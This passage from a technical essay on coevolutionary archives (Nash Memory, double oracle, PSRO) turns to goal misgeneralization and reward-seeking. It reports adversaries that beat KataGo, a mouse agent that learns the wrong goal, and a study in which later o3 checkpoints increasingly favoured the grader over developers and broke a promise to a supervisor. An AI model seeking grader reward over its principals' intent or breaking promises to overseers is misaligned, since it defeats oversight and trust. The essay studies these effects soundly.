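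The generator has to make up for this by producing L3 and T4 in the same generation. Otherwise, leaving aside the extra rule for undefeated learners, L3 cannot enter the archive. If each appears independently once in a thousand generations, they will take a million generations on average to appear together.

If the generator never produces certain kinds of tests, the archive will lack them too. For example, if it only produces compare-on-one tests with their highest number in the first dimension, learners can improve in that dimension indefinitely, satisfying both parts of de Jong's definition at every step, while their numbers in the other dimensions fall.

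Eventual convergence is also a very weak guarantee, because a generator that picks individuals at random meets the condition as well as any other. At a billion draws a second, such a generator would take around 10^28 years to hit one particular starting string of the 149-cell majority task.

Yo and de Jong accepted this limitation, noting that no bounds existed on how fast the archives approach their solution, so a good approximation might take infeasibly long. They proposed using an efficient coevolutionary algorithm as the generator and a monotonic archive to preserve its discoveries. They compared scoring methods as a step toward better generators.

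Szubert (2009), in *Coevolutionary Reinforcement Learning and its Application to Othello*, alternated coevolution with temporal difference learning, which improves a player by adjusting its estimate of one position toward its estimate of the next. The combination outperformed either method alone, particularly when the coevolutionary part kept an archive.

But an archive can also hinder the generator. Simione and Nolfi describe the Hall of Fame as guaranteeing historical but not global progress. It sometimes produced weaker robots, which they attribute to early convergence on a local optimum, encouraged by testing against ever more ancient opponents. A generator that has to satisfy IPCA's growing list of tests could have the same problem. Letting the generator evolve against its contemporaries, and using the archive only to record the results, avoids some of that pressure.

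Later work on speed has mostly taken a different approach. Lehre's theorem for Bilinear bounds the time an algorithm without an archive takes to first find a solution. *Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) also studies how efficiently competitive coevolution finds a Nash equilibrium, but considers only pure equilibria in zero-sum games. These analyses give rates only for narrow classes of games, while the archive proofs cover nearly any set of pass-or-fail tests but give no rates.

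## Archives that approach a Nash equilibrium

IPCA and MaxSolve store individuals, but a Nash equilibrium may be a mixture, so an archive for it has to store probabilities as well. A population can represent a mixture by the share of each strategy, but selection and mutation can easily disturb those shares, whereas an archive can record the probabilities directly. Benford and Lehre's guarantees of retention without an archive mostly concern strict equilibria.

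### Two simpler memories

A hall of fame scores new individuals against past champions. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each new champion is the best move against the entire hall, and ties go to a move other than the latest champion. If the hall starts with rock, the next two champions are paper, followed by three scissors, three rocks, three papers, and so on. The champions keep cycling, but after 99 of them the hall holds 34 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors.

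The hall as a whole therefore approaches the equilibrium, although no single champion does. Game theorists call this process *fictitious play*, in which each player makes the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. An algorithm that reports only its latest champion discards the useful result. The process depends on a long memory and on finding the best reply every time. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) describes a version for neural networks that kept only the last five opponents to save computation, and so lost the convergence guarantee.

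The *dominance tournament* is stricter, because a new champion enters the list only if it beats everyone already on it. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) used it in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* to monitor progress in a simulated robot duel. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose rock enters first and paper then enters by beating rock. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so it stays out. The list can't cycle, but it can't improve either, and paper remains the final champion even though scissors always beats paper.

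In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals study an algorithm that accepts a mutant only if it beats each of the last N individuals accepted. In games where the winning steps point evenly in all directions, the search still wanders at random, and early individuals keep beating later ones indefinitely, whatever N is. They fully prove this only for a simple symmetric class of these games.

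### How Nash Memory works

*A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) proposed Nash Memory, an archive that treats a cycle as part of the answer. It is for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players choose from the same strategies and the value of the game is 0. The archive keeps two sets of strategies. N holds those in the current answer, together with their probabilities, and M holds those that aren't in the current answer but may be needed again.

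Wang (2017), in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory*, sets out the procedure, which amounts to the following:

1. The search supplies some newcomers.
2. Each newcomer plays against N's mixture. If the mixture plays strategy i with probability p_i, newcomer t needs Σ p_i G(t, i) > 0 to stay. The memory discards the others.
3. The memory puts the successful newcomers together with N and M, and runs any encounters it lacks among them.
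4. It solves the small game consisting of just these strategies.
5. Strategies with positive probability in the solution become the new N. The rest go into M.
6. If M is over its size limit, the memory deletes some of its members.

Step 4 is a linear program. It looks for probabilities x_i that add up to 1 and make v as large as possible, subject to

Σ x_i G(i, j) ≥ v for every stored strategy j.

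The small game is also symmetric and zero-sum, so the best v is 0, which means the new mixture scores at least 0 against everything in N and M.

Here is the procedure on rock-paper-scissors when the search discovers one move at a time:

| Newcomer | Score against the old mixture | New mixture | M afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No mixture yet | All rock | Empty |
| Paper | 1 | All paper | Rock |
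| Scissors | 1 | One third each | Empty |

The second step is important because M keeps rock after the mixture stops using it. Paper beats rock, so rock drops out of the mixture, and a memory that stored only its current answer would delete it. When scissors arrives, rock is the only stored move that can beat it, so the solver puts rock back into the mixture. After that, no move scores above 0 against the mixture, so no new move can displace it.

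### What the ratchet holds

Ficici and Pollack call the memory a ratchet. With no limit on the size of M, a strategy that beats the current mixture stays in the pool permanently, so the memory can never return to that mixture. The strategy must be new to the pool, because nothing already there beats the mixture. In a finite game, the memory can therefore change its mixture at most as many times as there are strategies. If the search keeps trying every strategy, the memory ends with a mixture that none of them beats, which is an equilibrium.

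The ratchet holds only for stored strategies, though. Suppose the search finds rock, then scissors, then paper. Scissors loses to rock, so the memory discards it. Paper then beats rock and replaces it as the memory's entire answer. The new answer loses to scissors, which the old one beat, and the memory can't correct this until the search finds scissors again.

The worst case does not improve at every step either. Suppose strategy X never loses by more than 1, while newcomer Y beats X but would lose by 5 to some undiscovered strategy Z. When the memory switches from X to Y, its true worst case falls from −1 to −5. Oliehoek and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that any method that builds up the game piece by piece has this problem, because the unexplored part may always contain a strategy that does serious damage.

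Limiting the size of M removes even the guarantee for stored strategies. If M can hold nothing, rock has already been discarded when scissors arrives. The answer becomes all scissors, then all rock when rock returns, then all paper when paper returns, so the memory cycles just as the population does.

With a larger limit, a larger cycle can still cause trouble. Suppose 2k + 1 moves form a ring in which each move beats the k before it and loses to the k after it. Rock-paper-scissors is the case k = 1. If the search supplies the moves in order and M keeps fewer than k of the most recently retired ones, each new move beats everything in the memory and becomes the whole answer, so the memory cycles around the ring forever. If M had room for k retired moves, then when M first filled up, it would contain one that beats the next new move.

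Wang mentions three ways to choose what to delete: the strategies with the lowest ordinary scores, those that have taken part least in recent mixtures, or random members of M followed by those just released from N. The lowest-score rule seems risky because a strategy that loses to most others can be the only one that beats a particular opponent. Some size limit is hard to avoid in practice, since each strategy admitted has to play everything in the pool. Manning's *Using Resource-Limited Nash Memory to Improve an Othello Evaluation Function* (2010) used a size-limited version for this reason.

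### The intransitive numbers game

Ficici and Pollack tested their memory on a game by Watson and Pollack, who introduced a set of small number games in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* to study cycling in isolation. In the intransitive numbers game, each individual is a list of numbers. To compare two individuals:

1. Take the difference in each dimension, and ignore any dimension where it is smaller than a threshold ε.
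2. Of the remaining dimensions, find the one where the two individuals are closest.
3. The individual with the higher number in that dimension wins. If no dimension remains, they draw. (If several dimensions tie for closest, add up the signed differences.)

With whole numbers and ε = 1, (100, 50) beats (99, 99), because they are closest on the first dimension, where 100 is more than 99. Then (99, 99) beats (60, 51), also on the first dimension. But (60, 51) beats (100, 50), because they are closest on the second dimension, where 51 is more than 50. The three form a cycle, although (99, 99) is the best of them if the aim is high numbers. If 100 is the maximum, (100, 100) beats every other individual and is the only equilibrium.

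Suppose the search finds these three in the order (99, 99), (100, 50), (60, 51). An algorithm that keeps only the latest winner returns (60, 51). A dominance tournament accepts (100, 50) but rejects (60, 51), so it returns (100, 50). Nash Memory keeps (99, 99) in M when (100, 50) replaces it, then brings it back when the search finds (60, 51) and plays each of the three with probability one third. If the search then finds (100, 100), which beats all three, the mixture shrinks to that individual.

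In the experiment, Ficici and Pollack ran the search for 500 epochs. In each epoch, they evolved individuals against N's mixture for 30 generations, breeding 90 new ones from the ten best, and then updated the memory. The mixture doesn't change within an epoch, so each epoch is ordinary evolution with a fixed fitness function. Wang reports that Nash Memory outperformed both the dominance tournament and a memory that keeps the best individuals of recent generations.

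One reason not to read too much into this is that, as Wang points out, the original experiment represented each number by the count of 1s in a bit string, which makes extreme values very rare. With 20 bits, for example, a random string gives the value 10 about 18% of the time and the value 20 about once in a million. Part of the difficulty of reaching the top therefore came from the encoding, not from cycles.

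The game is also easier than its name suggests. Funes and Pujals proved that, on an unbounded two-dimensional version, a very simple algorithm makes steady progress without memory. It keeps one individual and replaces it with any mutant that beats it. More of the winning mutations go up than down, so on average the individual climbs at a constant speed. Memory matters more when the numbers have a maximum, as they did in Ficici and Pollack's experiment. Funes and Pujals found that in a bounded continuous space the same algorithm gets close to the best corner and then moves away again, because few of the winning steps near the corner lead upward.

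### Parallel Nash Memory

Nash Memory needs both players to have the same strategies, which rules out predators and prey, or sorting networks and their inputs. One workaround is to pair a strategy for each role into one compound strategy and have everybody play both roles. But the memory then has to give both halves of a pair the same probability. In this invented game, the first player chooses X or Y and receives the number shown, and the second player loses it:

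| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

At the equilibrium, the first player plays X a quarter of the time, the second plays u half the time, and the value is 1.5. A memory holding only the pairs (X, u) and (Y, v) can't represent this equilibrium, because X and u must have the same probability. The search would have to find another pair, such as (Y, u).

Oliehoek and colleagues removed the restriction in 2006 with Parallel Nash Memory, which keeps a separate N and M for each player. It solves the small game between the two pools and gives each player its own mixture. The guarantee carries over in a slightly different form, with each player's mixture getting at least the value of the small game against every stored opponent. With unlimited storage, the set of stored opponents only grows.

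To decide whether to admit newcomers, the algorithm takes one for each player, runs each against the other side's mixture and adds the two payoffs. It updates only if the sum is above 0. This works if both newcomers are true best replies, because neither can do worse than the current mixture. With a weaker search, the rule can reject a useful newcomer. If one newcomer gains 1 for its player and the other loses 2, the sum is −1, and the algorithm discards both.

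Wang noticed this problem and proposed admitting newcomers whenever either payoff is above 0. His objection is right, although his numerical example doesn't start from an equilibrium, because the man in it could do better by switching. His fix suits only games whose value is 0. In the game above, X and Y each get 1.5 against the equilibrium mixture, so they would pass his test without improving anything. Comparing each newcomer's payoff with its own player's current payoff avoids both problems.

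Poker was the natural test because a player who never bluffs is easy to read, so a good strategy has to be mixed. In *Coevolutionary Nash in Poker Games*, Oliehoek, Vlassis and de Jong (2005) evolved populations of pure policies for the two players by repeated comparison, aiming for a pair of secure mixed policies. The 2006 tests used a poker game with eight cards and, according to Wang, a search that computed best replies. Such a search is much stronger than most coevolutionary algorithms can offer, so these were favourable conditions for testing the memory.

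Wang extended the memory to games that aren't zero-sum and used it to work out how simulated robots behave. One population proposed settings for the robots' wheel speeds, and another evolved classifiers to tell imitation robots from real ones. The memory made learning faster, but the thesis gives two different figures for computing time, a cut of 35.4% in the abstract and a cut to 35% in the introduction. Games that aren't zero-sum can also have several equilibria with different payoffs. Wang's example of a couple choosing between football and opera has three, and the memory's answer depends on which one the solver returns.

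### The double oracle method

McMahan and colleagues published the *double oracle* method in 2003, the same year as Nash Memory. An oracle here is a procedure that computes the best reply to a given mixture of strategies. The method starts with one strategy for each player. In each round, it solves the current small game, uses the oracles to find each player's best reply to the other's mixture, and adds both replies to the game. It stops when neither reply is an improvement.

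On the earlier table of learners A, B, C and D, where A scores 9, 9 and 0 on the three tests, B scores 4 on each and C scores 0, 0 and 9, the method runs as follows:

| Learners in the game | Tests in the game | Equilibrium of the small game | Best reply by any learner | Best reply by any test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t1 | A against t1 | A gets 9 | t3 holds A to 0 |
| A | t1, t3 | A against t3 | C gets 9 | t3 holds A to 0 |
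| A, C | t1, t3 | Half A, half C against half t1, half t3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The method finds the equilibrium without ever adding B, D or t2. The true value of the game always lies between the last two columns, so they also show how far the method is from the equilibrium. Their difference is the *exploitability* of the current pair of mixtures, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies. Here the difference is 9, 9 and then 0, so it doesn't have to fall in every round.

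Oliehoek and colleagues describe Parallel Nash Memory as a generalization of double oracle to searches that don't always find the best reply. Unlike Parallel Nash Memory, double oracle keeps every strategy it adds, so it doesn't need a size-limited M.

### PSRO and the choice of meta-solver

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm from 2017, uses the same loop but trains each reply by reinforcement learning. Each player has a pool of trained agents. In every round, the algorithm:

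1. plays the agents in the pools against each other and records the average results in a table,
2. turns the table into a set of weights on each pool,
3. trains a new agent for each player against opponents drawn with those weights, and
4. adds the new agents to the pools.

The rule in the second step is the *meta-solver*. PSRO leaves it open, and by changing it one can recover several older algorithms. Suppose the opponent's pool holds t1, t2 and t3, added in that order, and the learners' pool already holds A and C:

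| Meta-solver | Weights on t1, t2, t3 | Best new learner | Older algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 0, 0, 1 | C, with 9 | Iterated best response |
| Equal weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A, with 6 | Fictitious play |
| Nash equilibrium of the table | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | A and C tie at 4.5 | Double oracle |

(Any other split between t1 and t2 would also work in the last row.) The outcomes are the same in every row, but the new agent's training objective differs. In ordinary coevolution, the weights on opponents come from the current mix in the population. PSRO requires the designer to choose a rule for setting them, which makes the choice of solution concept explicit.

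The choice of meta-solver only determines the weights. The new agent still maximizes its average outcome under them, which is expected utility with the weights as the distribution of tests. Learner B has the best worst case but doesn't have the best average under any weights, so no meta-solver will produce it as an exact best reply. A designer who needs one dependable agent, and can't draw a new one for each encounter, has to change how the agents train, not just the weights.

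Choosing a solution concept also involves choosing what the algorithm reports at the end. In rock-paper-scissors with equal weights on the agents in the pool, each new agent always plays one move, such as rock, that another move beats. The pool as a whole approaches the equilibrium, so the algorithm has to report the pool rather than the latest agent to give a result close to the equilibrium mixture.

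Some algorithms combine these designs. *Hall of Fame in Coevolutionary Algorithm for Stackelberg Security Games* (Żychowski, Mańdziuk and Perrault, 2024) adds a hall of fame with a mixed Nash equilibrium to an algorithm for games between a defender and an attacker. Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments used a loop much like PSRO's, in which a language model wrote each new player and every battle included all earlier champions. This is closest to weighting the champions equally, which suits the experiments' measure of success, an equal-weight average over human-written programs, better than searching for an equilibrium would.

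A meta-solver also has to account for errors in the table, since each cell is an average over a limited number of games. Lin's algorithm does this with a random bonus for rarely tried cells. An ordinary Nash solver treats every cell as exact, so a lucky result in a few games can give an agent too much weight. With 100 agents on each side, an accurate table requires results for 10,000 pairings, each of which may need many games.

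### When the search misses the best reply

Reinforcement learning and evolution rarely find an exact best reply, so Oliehoek and colleagues worked out what Parallel Nash Memory still guarantees without one. They define a *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium* as a pair of mixtures that neither player can improve on with one run of its own search, and they prove that if Parallel Nash Memory stops, it has reached such a pair. If each player's search always comes within ε of the best possible payoff, neither player can gain more than ε by any deviation, including those the search would miss.

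The double oracle example shows how much the result can depend on the search. Suppose the learners' search can find A, B and D but never C. In the second round, the best reply it finds to t3 is B, which scores 4. With only A and B available, the learners' side plays B and the value of the game is 4. The search then finds no improvement, so the method stops. But to keep A's expected score at or below 4, the tests' mixture has to put at least 5/9 of its weight on t3, and C would score at least 5 against any such mixture. The learners' side is guaranteed only 4 when 4.5 was possible, and nothing in the run shows that a better guarantee existed.

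If the search never finds an improvement, even the starting pair counts as an equilibrium of this kind. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the bound on ε, and nobody normally has such a bound for neural networks.

Oliehoek and colleagues tested the method on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier is trained to distinguish it from real data. Standard training changes both networks in small steps and at best guarantees a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps either side. This can be far from a true equilibrium. In a finite game, allowing mixtures removes this problem in principle, because a player can always move a little way toward a distant better strategy by playing it with a small probability, although the player still has to find that strategy.

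The data were points from 9 or 16 clusters. Ordinary training often missed some clusters, while the mixtures of networks covered all of them, though not always fully. The mixtures also usually had fewer parameters in total (1,463 against 7,653 in one case). Slowing the generator's learning covered more of each cluster but also produced more points outside the real data.

The researchers estimated exploitability by training new networks to attack the finished solutions. Small attackers could exploit the ordinary networks, but the mixtures lost almost nothing even against the largest attackers tried. This is good evidence that the mixtures were closer to an equilibrium. However, the attackers also came from limited searches, so their failure can't rule out a better attack. The estimate can even fall below zero, the minimum for true exploitability.

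## What objective can be attributed to an agent trained this way

Training attackers against a finished agent measures how much it can lose. It doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. People often answer that question by saying that the agent "was trained to win", but the phrase can refer to four different things. For a simulated predator robot, they are:

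| | Example | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | How soon the predator touched the prey in one chase | The record of that chase |
| Intended concept | Best average against competent prey | The designer |
| Implemented concept | Best average against the prey this run happened to produce | The scoring and selection code, plus a log of the opponents |
| The agent's own goal | Perhaps reaching the prey, perhaps driving toward anything that moves | The agent's behavior where those two differ |

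An agent's behavior doesn't show what its designer wanted. A predator that makes a thousand fast catches could have been meant to have a good average or to never fail. Knowing what the designer wanted also doesn't show what the code favors. Finally, training can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior during training. If the prey is the only thing that moves in the arena, a predator that chases prey and a predator that chases movement get the same score.

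The last row may also be empty. Here, an agent pursues a result if its choices change with the circumstances in ways that keep bringing the result about. Selection favored those of Hillis's networks that sort, but the networks don't pursue sorting or any other result, because each is a fixed list of comparisons and makes no choices.

### What choosing B reveals

Suppose an agent can play A, which scores 9, 9 and 0 on the three tests; B, which scores 4 on each; or C, which scores 0, 0 and 9. If it plays B, it cannot be maximizing its average outcome, whatever it believes about how likely each test is. For any mix of tests, either A or C averages at least 4.5, while B averages only 4.

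A coin toss between A and C also averages 4.5 on every test, which is higher than B's score on each. In finite games, each of these two facts implies the other. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, showed that a strategy is a best reply to no belief exactly when some mixed strategy does strictly better against everything the opponent can do. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the result to arbitrary compact strategy sets, which can be infinite.

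If a mixture of learners beats B on every test, it beats B on average under any belief about the tests. At least one member of the mixture must then do so too, so B is never a best reply. The converse follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, applied to a zero-sum game in which the learner's payoff is its gain over B. In this game, A gets 5, 5 and −4 on the three tests, and C gets −4, −4 and 5. If B is never a best reply, then for every mix of tests some learner has a positive average gain. The value of the game is therefore positive, so some mixture of learners gains on every test. Here, half A and half C gains 0.5 on each.

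Pearce examines what can be inferred from the rationality of the players, and calls the strategies that pass this kind of scrutiny rationalizable. B isn't rationalizable if the agent cares about the average of these numbers, but the agent may value the outcomes on a different scale. If the value of an outcome is its square root, A is worth 3, 3 and 0, B is worth 2 on every test, and C is worth 0, 0 and 3. When t3 has a weight of one half, A and C average 1.5, and B is best with 2. B stays best for any weight on t3 between one third and two thirds. With the weight on t3 at one half, raising the outcomes to any positive power below about 0.85 also makes B the best.

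An agent that chooses B may be guarding against the worst case, but it may also be maximizing expected value on another scale. It may be following minimax regret, since B's largest shortfall from the best result on a test is 5, while A's and C's are 9. Or it may never have learned to play A or C.

Further choices can narrow this down. Let E be another option, which scores 9, 9 and 3:

| Options | Weight on t3 | Best worst case | Minimax regret | Average square root | Average outcome |
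|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 | B | B | B | A or C |
| A, B, C | 1/10 | B | B | A | A |
| B, E | 1/2 | B | E | E | E |

The four rules give four different columns. But an agent that always picks B here might not be following the worst-case rule. It could be maximizing an average on a very cautious scale, such as −1/x³ for an outcome x, which makes a 0 infinitely bad. To distinguish the two, we would have to offer the agent another choice between B and E, with t3 made rarer. If t3's weight fell below about 40%, an agent maximizing this average would switch to E, while a worst-case agent would still pick B.

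### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its opponent improved along with it, and it became far stronger than any human. Adversaries that Wang and colleagues (2023) trained against fixed copies of KataGo won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. The adversaries were not good at Go in general, but their most effective attack led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones that it then failed to defend.

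This is strong evidence about which solution concept the training implemented. Go is a finite game with no hidden information, and the usual scoring prevents draws, so one of the two colors can always force a win. A player with the best worst case would win every game with that color, or at least half its games if the players alternate colors. KataGo fell far short of that. Its results are compatible with an excellent average against the opponents it met in self-play, which evidently used this attack too rarely to matter.

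*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeatedly training an adversary and then retraining the program against it, and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. None of them held up against newly trained adversaries. One defended program withstood the original adversary, but after further training with 8% of the compute used for the defense, the adversary beat it with a slight variant of the old strategy.

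These results are from 2024, and a better defense may exist. They are still striking because, as the paper points out, Go should be a favorable case. Unlike for A and B, good average performance and good worst-case performance don't fundamentally conflict in Go. A perfect player would have both, but self-play didn't find such a player.

The defeats are much weaker evidence about KataGo's goal. KataGo searches through possible continuations and compares them using a network's estimates, mainly of the chance of winning, so winning is an explicit criterion in its choice of moves. It loses because some of those estimates are badly wrong. The natural interpretation is therefore that it is trying to win but misjudges the position. The same defeats would be harder to interpret in an agent without such a search, because nothing in its design would show what its moves were for.

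### A mouse that learns the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them toward a goal the designer didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the solution concept used in training affects this. In the paper's simplest environment, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse could learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner.

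Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the best possible average. Real training only gets close to the best average, so it may well produce such a mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in every deployment maze, the mouse can fail in all of them. Their first theorem shows more generally that if the share of mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy that passes training pursues the wrong goal.

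Minimax regret doesn't leave this gap. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and on average over any mix of mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese exceeds this bound, because its regret is close to 1 in some mazes, depending on how much the reward shrinks with time.

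The experiments used three kinds of maze. The second contained a dish that usually held the cheese, and in the third the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of goal-separating mazes from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the finished agents on 256 mazes that separated the goals. They compared these methods:

- **Domain randomization** draws mazes from a fixed distribution, which amounts to maximizing expected utility.
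- **Prioritized level replay** keeps a store of the mazes on which the agent currently has the most regret, and trains on those.
- **ACCEL** does the same but also adds randomly edited copies of stored mazes.

Both regret methods came in two versions. One calculated the best possible result in each maze exactly, and the other estimated it from the agent's best result there so far.

With the fixed distribution, agents learned the intended goal only when goal-separating mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key environments, or about 1% in the dish environment. Below that, they did well on ordinary mazes but competently pursued the wrong goal in goal-separating ones. In the corner environment, every regret method succeeded when goal-separating mazes made up 1% of training. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

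The exception was the key environment, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than the fixed distribution. In mazes with many keys and few chests, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, so the estimate of the best possible return stays too low, and so does the estimated regret. When the share of goal-separating mazes was zero, ACCEL's editing also could not help unless the edits could create such mazes.

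In coevolutionary terms, the mazes are tests and the reward for reaching the cheese is the outcome. That reward was the same under every method and only the rule for choosing tests changed, yet the agent learned a different goal. This clearly demonstrates that the outcome function alone doesn't determine what an agent pursues.

The regret methods worked by raising the share of goal-separating mazes, so their success doesn't show that regret acts directly on the agent's goal. A designer who already knew which mazes those were could have made them 10% of the fixed distribution. Regret has the advantage of not requiring that knowledge, but it relies on the reward being correct even in rare mazes, where a designer is least likely to have checked it. Maximizing the worst-case return is not a substitute, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can still produce the wrong goal if some mazes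 allow only a low return. An impossible test causes the same problem for maximin.

### Whether agents pursue the score itself

The agent might also pursue the reward itself, rather than the cheese or the corner. In 2022, Alex Turner argued against expecting this. In common forms of reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses reward, a number, to adjust the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those are probably about trash.

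Training that selects for reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet animals pursue food and mates rather than genetic success.

The argument is even stronger for the coevolved predators, because the algorithm used their scores to choose which controllers to copy but never gave the controllers those scores. Turner later accepted that language models are a harder case, because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen their existing reasoning about reward.

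There is now some evidence that this happens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

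Their solution was to change the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the first style, the measure is

R(grader prefers it, developers don't) − R(developers prefer it, grader doesn't)

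and a positive value means that the model sides with the grader. They mostly reported the difference in log-odds, because a raw difference shrinks when rates are already close to 0% or 100%.

The reversal is needed because in early trials, when the documents gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, and the measure couldn't identify which party a model had been trained to serve. With the reversal, it mostly could. Højmark and colleagues trained three test models, one each to please the grader, the user and the developer, and the method identified the right party in nearly every case. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

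They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each other party grew during the run. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a second experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task:

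| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The early checkpoint's behavior depended somewhat on the grader, and the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily. If some documents were more convincing than others, that might explain a gap at one checkpoint, but not why the gap grew, since both checkpoints were given the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the change.

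All of this comes from a single run of a single model family and may not generalize. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This failure is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup was poor.

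The o3 result weakens Turner's forecast more than his argument. Being selected for reward still doesn't make an agent pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing it, which is why they needed an experiment. Their definition is also broader than Turner's target, which was mainly agents that value the reward signal for its own sake and would, for example, tamper with it. A model may try to please its grader as an end in itself or for some further purpose, and their method can't be used to distinguish the two.

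Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training favors equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Coevolution would add more. An agent could aim to win each encounter, to outrank the rest of its own population, or to get copied into the next generation. These aims can conflict under selection by rank, because sabotaging a rival in its own population helps an agent as much as improving does.

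### When the opponents keep changing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents whose grader stayed the same. The closest work on changing conditions is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which tries to predict an agent's goals from its training history. Brown and Young trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and observed them in more than 250 environments unlike those in training. But unlike coevolving opponents, the tasks didn't adapt to the agent.

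Some of the mathematics does carry over, with a twist. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, states how selection changes the average level of a trait. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the change is

Cov(score, trait) / average score

where Cov is the covariance between score and trait across the population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation closely tracks how traits spread in a simple model of reinforcement learning. Traits that correlated with reward became more common even though they did not cause it. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at all, however well it would have been rewarded.

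The covariance changes when the opponents change. Suppose a population is half A and half C, selection is proportional to score, and the trait is "does well on t3", which only C has. If t3 makes up a share w of the tests, the formula gives a change of w − 1/2 in the trait's frequency. The frequency falls by 30 percentage points in one generation when t3 is 20% of the tests and rises by 30 when it is 80%. Training can therefore remove a tendency a few generations after appearing to instill it, so a single checkpoint or phase of a cycle is poor evidence of what the whole run favors.

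Traits that help against every opponent don't undergo these reversals. Their covariance with the score stays positive, so they keep accumulating, while tricks that work on particular opponents spread and then decline. General skills are such traits, and reward-seeking could be too. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework that breaks down a change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it. The framework predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

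If that is right, a steady supply of new opponents might make reward-seeking more likely, at least in agents that can represent a grader. This is an extrapolation, because the opponents in a coevolutionary run may vary much less than a large collection of unrelated tasks. It also doesn't apply to a robot controller with a few sensors, because the controller can't represent its evaluation. For such agents, the wrong goal would be something like reaching the corner of the maze.

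Changing opponents can even favor a learner that no fixed mix of tests would, an effect biologists call bet-hedging. If t3's share of the tests alternates between 10% and 90% from one generation to the next, A averages 8.1 and then 0.9, C averages 0.9 and then 8.1, and B averages 4 in both. Under selection in proportion to score, each learner's share grows over two generations in proportion to the product of its two averages, which is 7.29 for A and C and 16 for B. B therefore more than doubles its share relative to each of the others every two generations, although it never has the highest score.

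Every generation used the plain average, and the winner's caution came from the swings in the mix of tests. Someone who examined only this cautious winner might conclude that the designer had asked for a good worst case. The effect requires large swings, with t3's share moving between less than 27% and more than 73%. It may also reverse once B has taken over, because B gets the same outcome on every test. Selection then no longer drives the swings, and under a steady mix A or C can grow again.

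### The case for a single goal

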